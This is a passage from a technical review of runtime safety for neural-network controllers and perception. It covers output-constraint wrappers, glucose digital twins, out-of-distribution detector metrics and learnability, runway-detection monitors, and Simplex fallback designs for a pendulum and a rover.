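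Engineers can also project the predicted motion, rather than the final output, onto the constraints. In *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints*, Finzi, Wang and Wilson (2020) studied systems such as chains of pendulums, whose rods have fixed lengths. Their network learns the system's energy as a function of Cartesian positions and momenta, and a formula removes any part of the predicted motion that would stretch a rod. Models usually describe the chain by its angles instead, which keeps the rods rigid automatically but makes the energy a much more complicated function to learn. The new models were 10 to 100 times more accurate than earlier ones that used angles. The explicit constraints made learning easier here, but engineers must know every constraint exactly, which is realistic for a rigid rod but not for a human body.

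### Keeping a network close to a reference model

Often the available knowledge is a whole model, such as a physiological simulator, rather than a list of formulas. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, developed a wrapper that keeps a network's outputs close to those of a reference model *M*, even if engineers can only run *M* and not look inside it. They require every output to stay within a distance δ of the reference:

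$$\lVert M(s) - f(s) \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

where *s* combines the current state and the control input, and *f* is the network's prediction of the next state.

The method first collects inputs from the training data and adds unlabelled ones from situations that matter, such as a car at rest. An algorithm called a growing neural gas chooses a few hundred or thousand representative points, which the paper calls memories. Each memory gets a cell containing the inputs that lie closer to it than to its neighbours. The software samples points in each cell, runs the reference model on them and records the lowest and highest value of each output. In the theoretical version, the wrapper clips the network's output to this range. The trained version squeezes it into the range smoothly:

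$$\text{output} = \text{Lo}(s) + \sigma(f(s))\,\big(\text{Up}(s) - \text{Lo}(s)\big)$$

Lo and Up are the limits for the cell that contains *s*, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Smaller cells give a tighter guarantee. Let *L* be the fastest rate at which the reference model's output can change with its input, and let |*S*| be the largest distance between two points in a cell. If the reference model is continuous, it takes every value between Lo and Up somewhere in the cell. So whatever the network outputs at an input *s* in the cell, the reference model gives the same value at some input at most |*S*| away. Their outputs at *s* therefore differ by at most *L*|*S*|.

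The valve network that extends a straight line beyond its data predicts a flow of 135% of the pump's capacity for an opening of 90%. If a reference model gives flows that rise steadily from 96% to 98% between openings of 80% and 90%, and this interval forms one cell, clipping reduces the prediction to 98%. The reference changes by 0.2 points per point of opening and the cell is 10 points wide, so the clipped output in this cell can never be more than 2 points from the reference.

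However, the limits come from samples, which may miss the extremes and so cause the wrapper to change correct outputs, even some that match the reference model exactly. If the software samples only openings of 82%, 85% and 87%, it records a range of 96.4% to 97.4%. The guarantee of 2 points still holds, because the reference model takes every value in that range within the cell. But if the network correctly predicts 98% at an opening of 90%, the wrapper lowers the prediction to 97.4%.

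Sridhar and colleagues also derive a limit on this added error. If the original network is within ε of the true value everywhere, the wrapped network is within

$$2\varepsilon + \alpha \max_k |S^k|$$

where α is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change, and the maximum is the size of the largest cell. The paper assumes that the real system itself conforms to the reference model, and the result depends on this. If the true value is 100 throughout a cell and the reference always gives 150, the wrapper will turn a perfect prediction of 100 into 150, however small the cell is.

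Keeping the cells small is also difficult when there are many inputs. The glucose model in the study has 30, and splitting the range of each in half would create more than a billion cells, compared with the 2,000 that the team used. Real inputs fill only a small part of that space, so the useful cells may be smaller than this comparison suggests, but rare inputs are likely to fall in large cells.

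### Cars, drones and an artificial pancreas

The team tested the wrapper on data from three simulators. They compared each wrapped network with an ordinary one and with one trained by the augmented Lagrangian method, a penalty method that adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

For the car, the reference was a simple model of a vehicle's motion. When the car started at rest with zero control input, the ordinary network and the one trained with penalties both predicted a large drift over 20 steps. The wrapped networks predicted little or no movement. On the inputs chosen to represent a car at rest, the wrapper reduced the average violation by about four orders of magnitude and the largest by about three. The wrapped networks' prediction error was similar to that of the other networks or slightly higher, as the theory suggests. Training them took fewer than 300 steps, compared with 12,000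 for the penalty method.

For drones, the reference was a standard flight model, and the extra inputs represented hovering. Violations fell by up to six orders of magnitude, with a similar prediction error. Increasing the number of memories from 1,000 to 2,000 made a large difference.

In the artificial-pancreas test, the networks predicted a simulated patient's glucose 25 minutes ahead. The reference was a linear model in which insulin can only lower glucose. The team then increased the insulin in each test input and measured how much the forecast rose when it should have fallen.

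| Network | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.32 |
| Trained with penalties | 3.81 | 1.25 |
| Wrapped, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Wrapped, 1,500 memories | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Wrapped, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The penalties made almost no difference here. The wrapper worked much better but did not remove the fault entirely, because it guarantees only that forecasts stay close to a model that responds correctly, so a forecast can still move slightly the wrong way. The sign rule of Kushner and colleagues rules out even small violations, but it applies only to constraints on the direction of a response.

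All three tests used simulated data, so the method may perform worse in practice. A simulator usually follows equations much like those of the reference model, but a real patient may not follow either set of equations.

### A simulated patient checked part by part

*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these ideas to real people's records. A digital twin is a model of one person on which developers can test treatments. The team started with equations for quantities such as the insulin under the skin and the glucose in the blood, and replaced each equation with a small network that receives only that equation's inputs. They simulated 323,400 days of data and trained the ten networks on about 60% of them, with penalties for impossible values such as a negative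 amount of carbohydrate.

The equations also show whether each network's output should rise or fall as an input increases. For example, insulin leaves the tissue under the skin faster when there is more of it, so the rate of change in that network must fall as the amount rises. The team checked such properties with the two-copy method. Two of the networks satisfied them for every input. The other eight violated a property for some inputs, but only slightly, by at most 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose.

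In these equations, insulin moves glucose from the blood into other tissues, which lowers blood glucose, and some of that glucose later returns, which raises it. The signs of the two effects alone do not determine the net result, so a model can get both signs right and still be wrong about the overall change in blood glucose.

To model individuals, the team added a larger network for each person, trained on two weeks of records that included heart rate and sleep. The reported checks cover only the shared part. The personal network also receives the quantities that describe insulin's effect, so its output could in principle outweigh the shared part's correct response to insulin.

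The 394 finished twins matched the real people well on average. They spent 75.1% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 74.4% for the real people, and 2.5% of the time below 70, compared with 3.0%. The closest conventional twins, built by fitting the equations to each person, spent 7.1% of the time below 70. But the new twins spent too little time below 70 in two important situations. Around physical activity the figure was 2.7%, compared with 3.8% in reality, and around meals it was 1.9%, compared with 3.4%. Both differences were too large to pass the team's equivalence test. A developer who tested a pump controller on these twins might therefore underestimate how often it causes low glucose after exercise.

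Individual forecasts were also far from exact, with a root mean square error of 41 mg/dL at one hour and 54 mg/dL at two hours. A constraint rules out only one kind of mistake, so a network that always satisfies it can still make many others.

### When the constraint is wrong

A reference model can become outdated. If a patient's sensitivity to insulin falls over a year, engineers can retrain the network on recent data, but a wrapper based on the old sensitivity will pull the network's forecasts back towards the old response. This makes the forecasts worse until engineers update the reference model too.

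Rules that sound like laws can also have exceptions. The rule that braking never increases a car's speed fails on a steep icy hill. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car with its wheels locked will speed up on any slope steeper than 10%. A model that always obeyed the rule could not predict this dangerous acceleration.

Limits on the rate of change have the same weakness. A monitor with a limit of 25 mg/dL in five minutes would discard the last reading of the clinical-trial trace that fell to 43 mg/dL, because that reading was 29 mg/dL lower than the one before it. If the reading was accurate, it was the clearest sign of a dangerous fall. Raising the limit to 35 mg/dL would keep the reading but also let more sensor errors through.

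It therefore seems sensible to build in only constraints with no known exceptions, such as conservation of mass, and to use the others to raise alarms. An alarm leaves the unusual value for a person or another component to examine, whereas a built-in constraint replaces it.

That replacement can also hide a failure. A flow prediction of 135% is an obvious sign that the valve network is working outside its training data, but after clipping, the rest of the plant receives an ordinary-looking 98%. Engineers can keep the warning by recording how far the wrapper moved each output, in this case 37 percentage points. The smooth version that Sridhar and colleagues trained gives no such warning, because its network never produces an impossible flow.

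## How well the detectors work

A monitor can miss an input that should cause an alarm, or it can raise a false alarm. Researchers usually measure both mistakes on a test set of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor that does very well on such a test can still be useless in a car.

### Alarm rates and summary scores

The true-alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that cause an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so both rates are needed to judge a detector.

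The AUC, often written AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It measures how often a detector scores an unfamiliar input higher than a familiar one.

Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Researchers lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar test inputs, then count the false alarms. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) report this rate in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use nearly the same abbreviation for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues also used this second measure for the energy score.

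The two figures can differ a lot. Suppose familiar inputs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUC is then 0.91. A threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs also raises an alarm for 61% of the familiar ones, while a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs misses 25% of the unfamiliar ones.

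### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

If a share π of all inputs is unfamiliar, and the monitor has a true-alarm rate *t* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,t}{\pi\,t + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a monitor that detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones will be correct in about 1.9% of its alarms (0.00095/0.0509). A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, about 36 of them unfamiliar. The monitor would detect about 34 of those and raise about 1,800 false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

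On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The AUC does not reflect the difference because, as *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out, it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

Published detectors also give mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. In one of their best results on real photographs, Henriksson and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.972. When set to detect 95% of unfamiliar inputs, that detector also flagged 10.4% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

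### Averaging over several frames

A monitor can reduce false alarms by averaging its scores over several frames. How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are. If every pair among *n* frames has correlation ρ, and each score has variance σ², the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

If the frames are independent (ρ = 0), the variance keeps falling as the number of frames *n* grows, but if ρ = 0.5, it never falls below half its original value.

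The table applies this to a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate on single frames. It assumes that scores are normally distributed, the monitor makes one decision per second, the threshold keeps detection at 95%, and unfamiliar situations take up one second in 1,000.

| Frames used for each decision | False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
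| One | 5% | 180 | 2% |
| Ten, correlation 0.9 | 3.6% | 128 | 3% |
| Ten, correlation 0.5 | 0.26% | 9 | 27% |
| Ten, independent | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 100% |

A monitor's errors on neighbouring video frames are rarely independent, because its scores on those frames are rarely independent. If it misses an overturned lorry in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next nine. A 5% miss rate may therefore mean that the monitor misses one object in 20 completely, rather than missing each object in one frame in 20.

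### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

These rates count an alarm as correct if the input was unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because what endangers people is a wrong output. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. A perfect monitor in their sense rejects every input outside this set and accepts all the others. It accepts an unfamiliar image that the network classifies correctly and rejects a familiar one that the network gets wrong.

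One study tested how much the choice of detection target matters by combining three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images each. Three of the nine sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained deliberate attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 test cases. The study then used the labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Even with new kinds of object, where the network cannot be right, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. With the other sets, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

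The 7% figure depends on what share of the test images are unfamiliar. For example, a network might be wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on all unfamiliar ones. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 95% of the errors. If one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it catches only 2%, because almost all the errors come from familiar inputs. Those errors may be less serious on average, but a monitor that checks only for novelty misses them.

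The target also affected how six monitors ranked in a comparison by Guérin and colleagues. A monitor that records the range of the network's internal values caught more wrong outputs than the others, but was not the best at catching unfamiliar inputs. When the team built it only from training images that the network classified correctly, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision did not change.

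There are still good reasons to monitor the inputs. Engineers can measure how well a monitor catches errors only when they know the right answers. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, note that these answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers track changes in the inputs and predictions instead. A correct output in untested conditions is also weak evidence that the next one will be correct. But Guérin and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide when an input counts as "unfamiliar". At one level of added brightness, their network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but the network was still right more than 80% of the time.

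Li and colleagues accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be a sensible goal, but argue that a classifier's features and confidence are the wrong tools for it. The features may lack details that a monitor needs, as in the example of the overturned lorry. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

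Confidence can also be low for familiar images. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network's confidence is low. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUC was only about 0.6. An alarm on such a photograph is a mistake if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar images, but it may be useful if the monitor is meant to catch wrong outputs, because low-confidence outputs are more likely to be wrong.

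### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

A study from April 2026 tested both kinds of monitor on a safety-critical task. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. Guérin and two of his earlier co-authors belong to the team, which now treats monitors of inputs and of errors as complementary. It tested three:

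- An operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal approach.
- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- A network monitor compares values from the detector's last layer with those recorded for correct detections.

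The images were synthetic views from Google Earth. The team split them by runway to avoid leakage and tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20% of the images.

The paper gives its results as shares of all images. Dividing by the number of wrong outputs gives the true-alarm rate for errors, and dividing by the number of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate.

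| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 20% | 19% |
| Network | 20% | 8% |
| Operating conditions and network | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The network monitor was the best of the three on these images. The other two were hardly better than chance at finding wrong outputs, since rejecting a random fifth of the images would have caught a fifth of the errors. The operating-conditions monitor, though, is meant to enforce limits that the designers set in advance, not to find wrong outputs.

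Combining the three monitors does not show that each specialises in failures that the others miss. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because the combination catches nearly as many errors as the monitors' separate totals added together. But three unrelated monitors with the same individual rates would do at least as well, catching about 51% of the errors and rejecting 40% of the correct outputs.

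The team then degraded the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect the degradation. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors.

| Images | Outputs that were wrong | Image monitor: wrong caught / correct rejected | Network monitor: wrong caught / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
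| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image monitor caught every error on noisy images by rejecting practically all of them. It detected that the images were unfamiliar but did not distinguish correct outputs from errors. In heavy fog, it also rejected nearly all of the correct outputs, which made up more than two-thirds of the total. Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable because degraded images are rare in practice. However, the monitor accepted most images with medium frosted blur, so it does not detect every kind of degradation.

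The network monitor did worse than chance in heavy noise, where it rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. This may be because it checks the values behind each detection, and if noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, there may be no detection to check.

Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out unusual images first and using the network monitor on the rest, but say the combined monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the method, so more sophisticated ones may do much better. They also judged each image separately, whereas a real landing approach would supply a long series of images of the same runway.

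### When detection can be learned

Better monitors may not be enough, because some unfamiliar inputs cannot be recognised from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when an algorithm can succeed. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the best possible detector as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

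Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone generally fails if the two kinds of input overlap. For example, a region might contain 10% of the familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones, with all other inputs easy to tell apart. Accepting inputs in this region misses half of the unfamiliar inputs, while rejecting them causes false alarms on 10% of the familiar ones. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 0.5α for accepting and 0.1(1 − α) for rejecting, so rejecting is better once α exceeds one-sixth. The familiar examples contain no information about α, so no algorithm can determine from them which choice is better.

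Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on the detectors *h* that training could produce:

$$\min_h\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

*R*<sub>in</sub> is the error rate on familiar inputs and *R*<sub>out</sub> the error rate on unfamiliar ones. The equation holds for every α only if a single detector minimises both. In the example, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but no single detector avoids both kinds of error.

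Detection can be impossible even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection for all such data only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far larger than any dataset could cover.

Detection can be learnable under stronger assumptions. If there are only finitely many familiar distributions and inputs lie in a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector performs close to the best possible on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. Under some further conditions, detection is also learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

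*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a monitor for cases where every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. The monitor accepts any input within τ of a training example, since that input must be familiar, and rejects the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. The paper also proves that without such a gap or some other assumption, such as a smooth density, no algorithm works in every case, even if the number of examples may vary from one case to another.

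Filling the region can take an enormous number of examples when there are many inputs. If τ is about a tenth of each input's range, 30 inputs give roughly 10<sup>30</sup> cells to fill, although real data usually occupy only a small fraction of them. The engineers must also know τ, which requires knowing something about inputs they have never seen.

These theorems concern the worst case within a class of problems, so they do not imply that a particular monitor will fail on a particular road. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. For a car, a gap between street scenes and random noise is plausible, but a gap between a familiar traffic sign and a rare variant of it is much less likely. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

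### What benchmark scores leave out

Many benchmarks use unfamiliar images that differ greatly from the familiar ones, which makes detection easier than it would be on the road. Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested three detectors on other images. These are the AUCs for the simplest detector, which uses the network's confidence.

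| Network | Other small photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| VGG16 | 0.849 | 0.893 | 0.330 |
| WRN-28 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.977 |
| WRN-40 | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.838 |

Noise was easy to detect with two of the networks, but VGG16 usually gave it higher confidence than real photographs. A benchmark that used only DenseNet-121 would not have shown this. Excluding VGG16's failure on noise, the other small photographs were the hardest set on average, partly because some of them show the same classes as CIFAR-10. The test counts these photographs as unfamiliar, so it penalises a detector for accepting objects that the network was trained to recognise.

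Small changes in the network also affect how well a detector works. Among versions of the network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUC varied by as much as 10% on the other photographs and 20% on the house numbers. Some of this variation came from detectors with badly chosen settings, but the AUC of the confidence score, which has no settings, varied too. Engineers who retrain a network therefore need to test its detector again, even if the network's accuracy has barely changed.

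Researchers often tune a detector on the same unfamiliar images they use to test it. Henriksson and colleagues tried 168 combinations of settings for ODIN, a more elaborate detector, on each network and kept the one with the best average AUC over the test sets. Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best F1 score, which requires knowing which test images should cause an alarm. Even the false-alarm rate at 95% detection depends on a threshold nobody could set in advance for an unknown hazard. Engineers can avoid this problem by using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, since they can set it from familiar data alone.

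Training on unfamiliar images can also improve a network's benchmark score while making its predictions less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of other images, it detected most kinds of new object better, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. The lost accuracy could matter more than the better detection for a car that has to keep driving in light rain.

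### What each kind of monitor misses

Input monitors, uncertainty estimates and constraint checks miss different failures. The table compares them on five failures of the kinds described earlier.

| Failure | Input monitor | Uncertainty from an ensemble | Constraint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow forecast of 150% of the pump's capacity, beyond the recorded valve openings | Catches it | May miss it, because the networks extrapolate alike | Catches it |
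| Glucose forecast that rises with insulin, after ordinary readings | Misses it | Misses it if all the networks learned the same rule | Catches it if engineers test an added dose |
| Overlooked stop sign of a new design | May catch it | May catch it | Misses it, because a junction without a sign is possible |
| Confident forecast that a creeping car will pull out, when it may stop | Misses it | May catch it, if the networks disagree | Misses it, because both outcomes are possible |
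| Forecasts that become wrong as a patient's response to insulin weakens | Misses it at first | Misses it | Usually misses it |

Comparing the forecasts with later glucose readings would reveal the last failure, but only after the controller has acted on them.

These differences are a reason to combine monitors, but the measured benefits are modest. Li and colleagues added a feature-distance score to a confidence score. The sum worked better than either score alone for some networks on texture images, but had no clear advantage on two other collections. Both scores fail when an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, because the network calculates its confidence from those features. Dario and colleagues combined more varied monitors, but did not check the outputs against known constraints. Neither study therefore measures what such a check would add to the other two kinds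 of monitor.

Engineers must also decide how to combine the alarms. If any one of three monitors can stop the system, their false-alarm rates may add up, so keeping the total below 0.1% could mean allowing each only about 0.03%. The stricter thresholds needed to do this make each monitor miss more failures. Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss failures that only one of them can detect, such as a forecast with the wrong response to insulin.

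## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safe action available and enough time to take it. If a monitor detects fog one second before a collision, it has worked correctly, but the car will probably still crash.

### The time an alarm needs

Before the system can reach a safe state, the monitor must detect the problem, the software must choose a response, the actuator must carry it out, and the physical process must react.

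Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary object that its network has missed. The monitor takes 0.7 seconds to raise an alarm, about as long as the fastest alarm took in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated rain. The other figures are invented.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.7 | 14 |
| Decision | 0.1 | 2 |
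| Actuation (brake pressure builds up) | 0.2 | 4 |
| Response (braking at 7 metres per second squared) | 2.9 | 29 |
| Total | 3.9 | 49 |

If the object is 40 metres away when the problem starts, the car has 20 metres left when it begins to brake, and hits the object at about 11 metres per second. To stop in time, it would have to start braking within 0.57 seconds. Rain can make this worse, because rain that degrades the network's predictions also makes the road slippery. If the slippery road halves the car's deceleration, braking alone takes 57 metres.

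An insulin pump has more time to respond but fewer options. Suppose a pump gives someone three units of insulin they did not need, and the alarm comes 15 minutes later, when their glucose is 150 mg/dL. The pump can stop delivering insulin at once, but under the simple decay model that Zhang and colleagues use, 94% of the dose has yet to act. If each unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the remaining 2.8 units will lower it by about 113 mg/dL, to a dangerous 37 mg/dL.

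Withholding background insulin works too slowly. At one unit an hour, the pump would need almost three hours to withhold 2.8 units, and the effect would be delayed further because insulin acts slowly. The person has to eat sugar, which is a problem if they are asleep. The pump therefore needs to check a dose before delivering it.

### A fallback controller and the states it can recover

The Simplex architecture is a common way to organise such checks. Engineers originally developed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance but not fully trusted controller (here, the neural network), a simpler fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

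The switching rule depends on the recoverable set *R*, which contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If $x_{t+1}$ is the state that the network's next command would produce, the rule is

$$\text{use the network if } x_{t+1} \in R, \text{ and otherwise use the fallback}$$

For a car approaching a stationary object, the fallback might be full braking. If the car is at a distance *d*, travels at speed *v*, can decelerate at *a* and needs a time τ before the brakes work fully, it can recover as long as

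$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with τ = 0.3 seconds and *a* = 7, the limit is about 35 metres.

For the pump, the fallback is to stop delivering insulin. If we ignore food and the slow rise in glucose that follows when background insulin stops, the person stays above 70 mg/dL as long as

$$G - S \cdot \text{IOB} \;\ge\; 70$$

where *G* is the current glucose, *S* is how much one unit lowers it, and IOB is the insulin still active. At 150 mg/dL with *S* = 40, the limit is two active units, so the monitor would have refused the three-unit dose. But the calculation needs the right value of *S*. If a unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 60 mg/dL, two units would take it down to 30. Engineers therefore have to use the highest plausible sensitivity, which means that some people will get less insulin than they need.

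Under this rule, the monitor doesn't need to check whether the network is right. The network can make mistakes without causing an alarm as long as the fallback can still correct the result, so the rule can avoid many of the false alarms raised by monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems of this kind. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated parts) separated the neural network from the monitor, the fallback and the motors, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side should not stop the safety functions.

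One system balanced a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The team approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid,

$$R = \{x : x^{\top} P x < 1\}$$

and chose the matrix *P* to make the ellipsoid as large as possible without including states that the fallback could not bring back to balance. The fallback was a standard linear controller. The monitor calculated $x^{\top} P x$ every 2 milliseconds, and the control program sent a motor command every 4 milliseconds. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback restored its balance, and the network took over again.

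The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's command arrived late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds, even though the network had only 769 parameters. A larger network would need faster hardware or a slower control loop.

The other system was a rover that drove along a 20-metre course through corridors. Its monitor used distances from a lidar. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

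In another test, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The speed limits took effect several times, and the rover finished the course without a collision or a safety stop. This is good evidence that a fallback can prevent a collision when a network operates outside its training conditions, but the paper describes individual runs and gives no failure rate. The team had also made the side zones small to avoid false stops in a two-metre-wide corridor, assuming that the network would never exceed 1 metre per second.

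### Switching too late or too often

The pendulum's monitor checked the current state rather than the predicted next one, so a single bad command could have moved the pole out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction. They left it out because of limited time and computing power, and report that the problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated starting points on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them.

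A simpler protection is to switch earlier. If $x^{\top} P x$ can rise by at most 0.2 before the fallback takes effect, the monitor should switch at 0.8. A longer delay needs a larger margin, which shrinks the region where the network can operate.

If the monitor switched back too soon, the system could alternate rapidly between the controllers, which can make it unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. The pendulum's monitor therefore used a lower threshold for the return and gave control back to the network only when $x^{\top} P x$ fell below 0.1. Since this value grows with the square of the deviation, the pole had to come back to within about 32% of the distance from perfect balance to the boundary.

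This gap between the thresholds works well after a brief disturbance such as a push. But if the cause persists, each time the network regains control it will drive the system back to the boundary. The rover avoided this by staying stopped until a person confirmed that it could continue.

### When the fallback uses the same perception

A fallback can recover the system only if it has accurate information about the system's state. Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of the rover's safety functions because lighting and perspective make distances estimated from images less reliable. But the driving network, the monitor and the fallback all got their distances from the same lidar processing, so if the lidar had missed a glass door, all three would have missed it.

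This dependence is harder to avoid in a car. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note that for many systems it is hard to design a simple controller that works without learned perception. The usual responses are therefore emergency braking or handing control to a driver. Emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway because the car behind may not stop in time, and pulling over requires the car to find a clear space beside the road.

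Shared causes of failure can remove most of the benefit of a fallback controller. Suppose the network and the fallback each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. If 1% of the network's failures come from conditions that also defeat the fallback, such as thick smoke, both fail together about once in a million demands, which is 100 times as often.

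The system can sometimes improve its estimate instead of abandoning it. Ferreira and colleagues mention backup sensors, software that removes fog from images, and less specific labels. For example, a network that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could report "vehicle". In the Tempe crash, a stable label such as "moving object" might have preserved the pedestrian's tracking history. These methods require knowing roughly what went wrong. Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on an improved prediction when the object belongs to none of the network's classes.

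### Handing control to a person

A person can see the scene independently of the system, but needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. If this takes five seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time. Ferreira and colleagues call handover hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. The person may also be inattentive, as the operator in Tempe was, and people can learn to ignore real alarms if false ones are frequent.

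The system is safer if it reduces the danger before it asks for help. If the car has already slowed to 10 metres per second, it travels only 50 metres in the same five seconds, and its braking distance falls from 29 metres to 7. The rover stopped before it asked for confirmation. A pump can stop delivering insulin before it wakes its wearer, but someone still has to respond if too much insulin is already active.

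### What standards and regulators require

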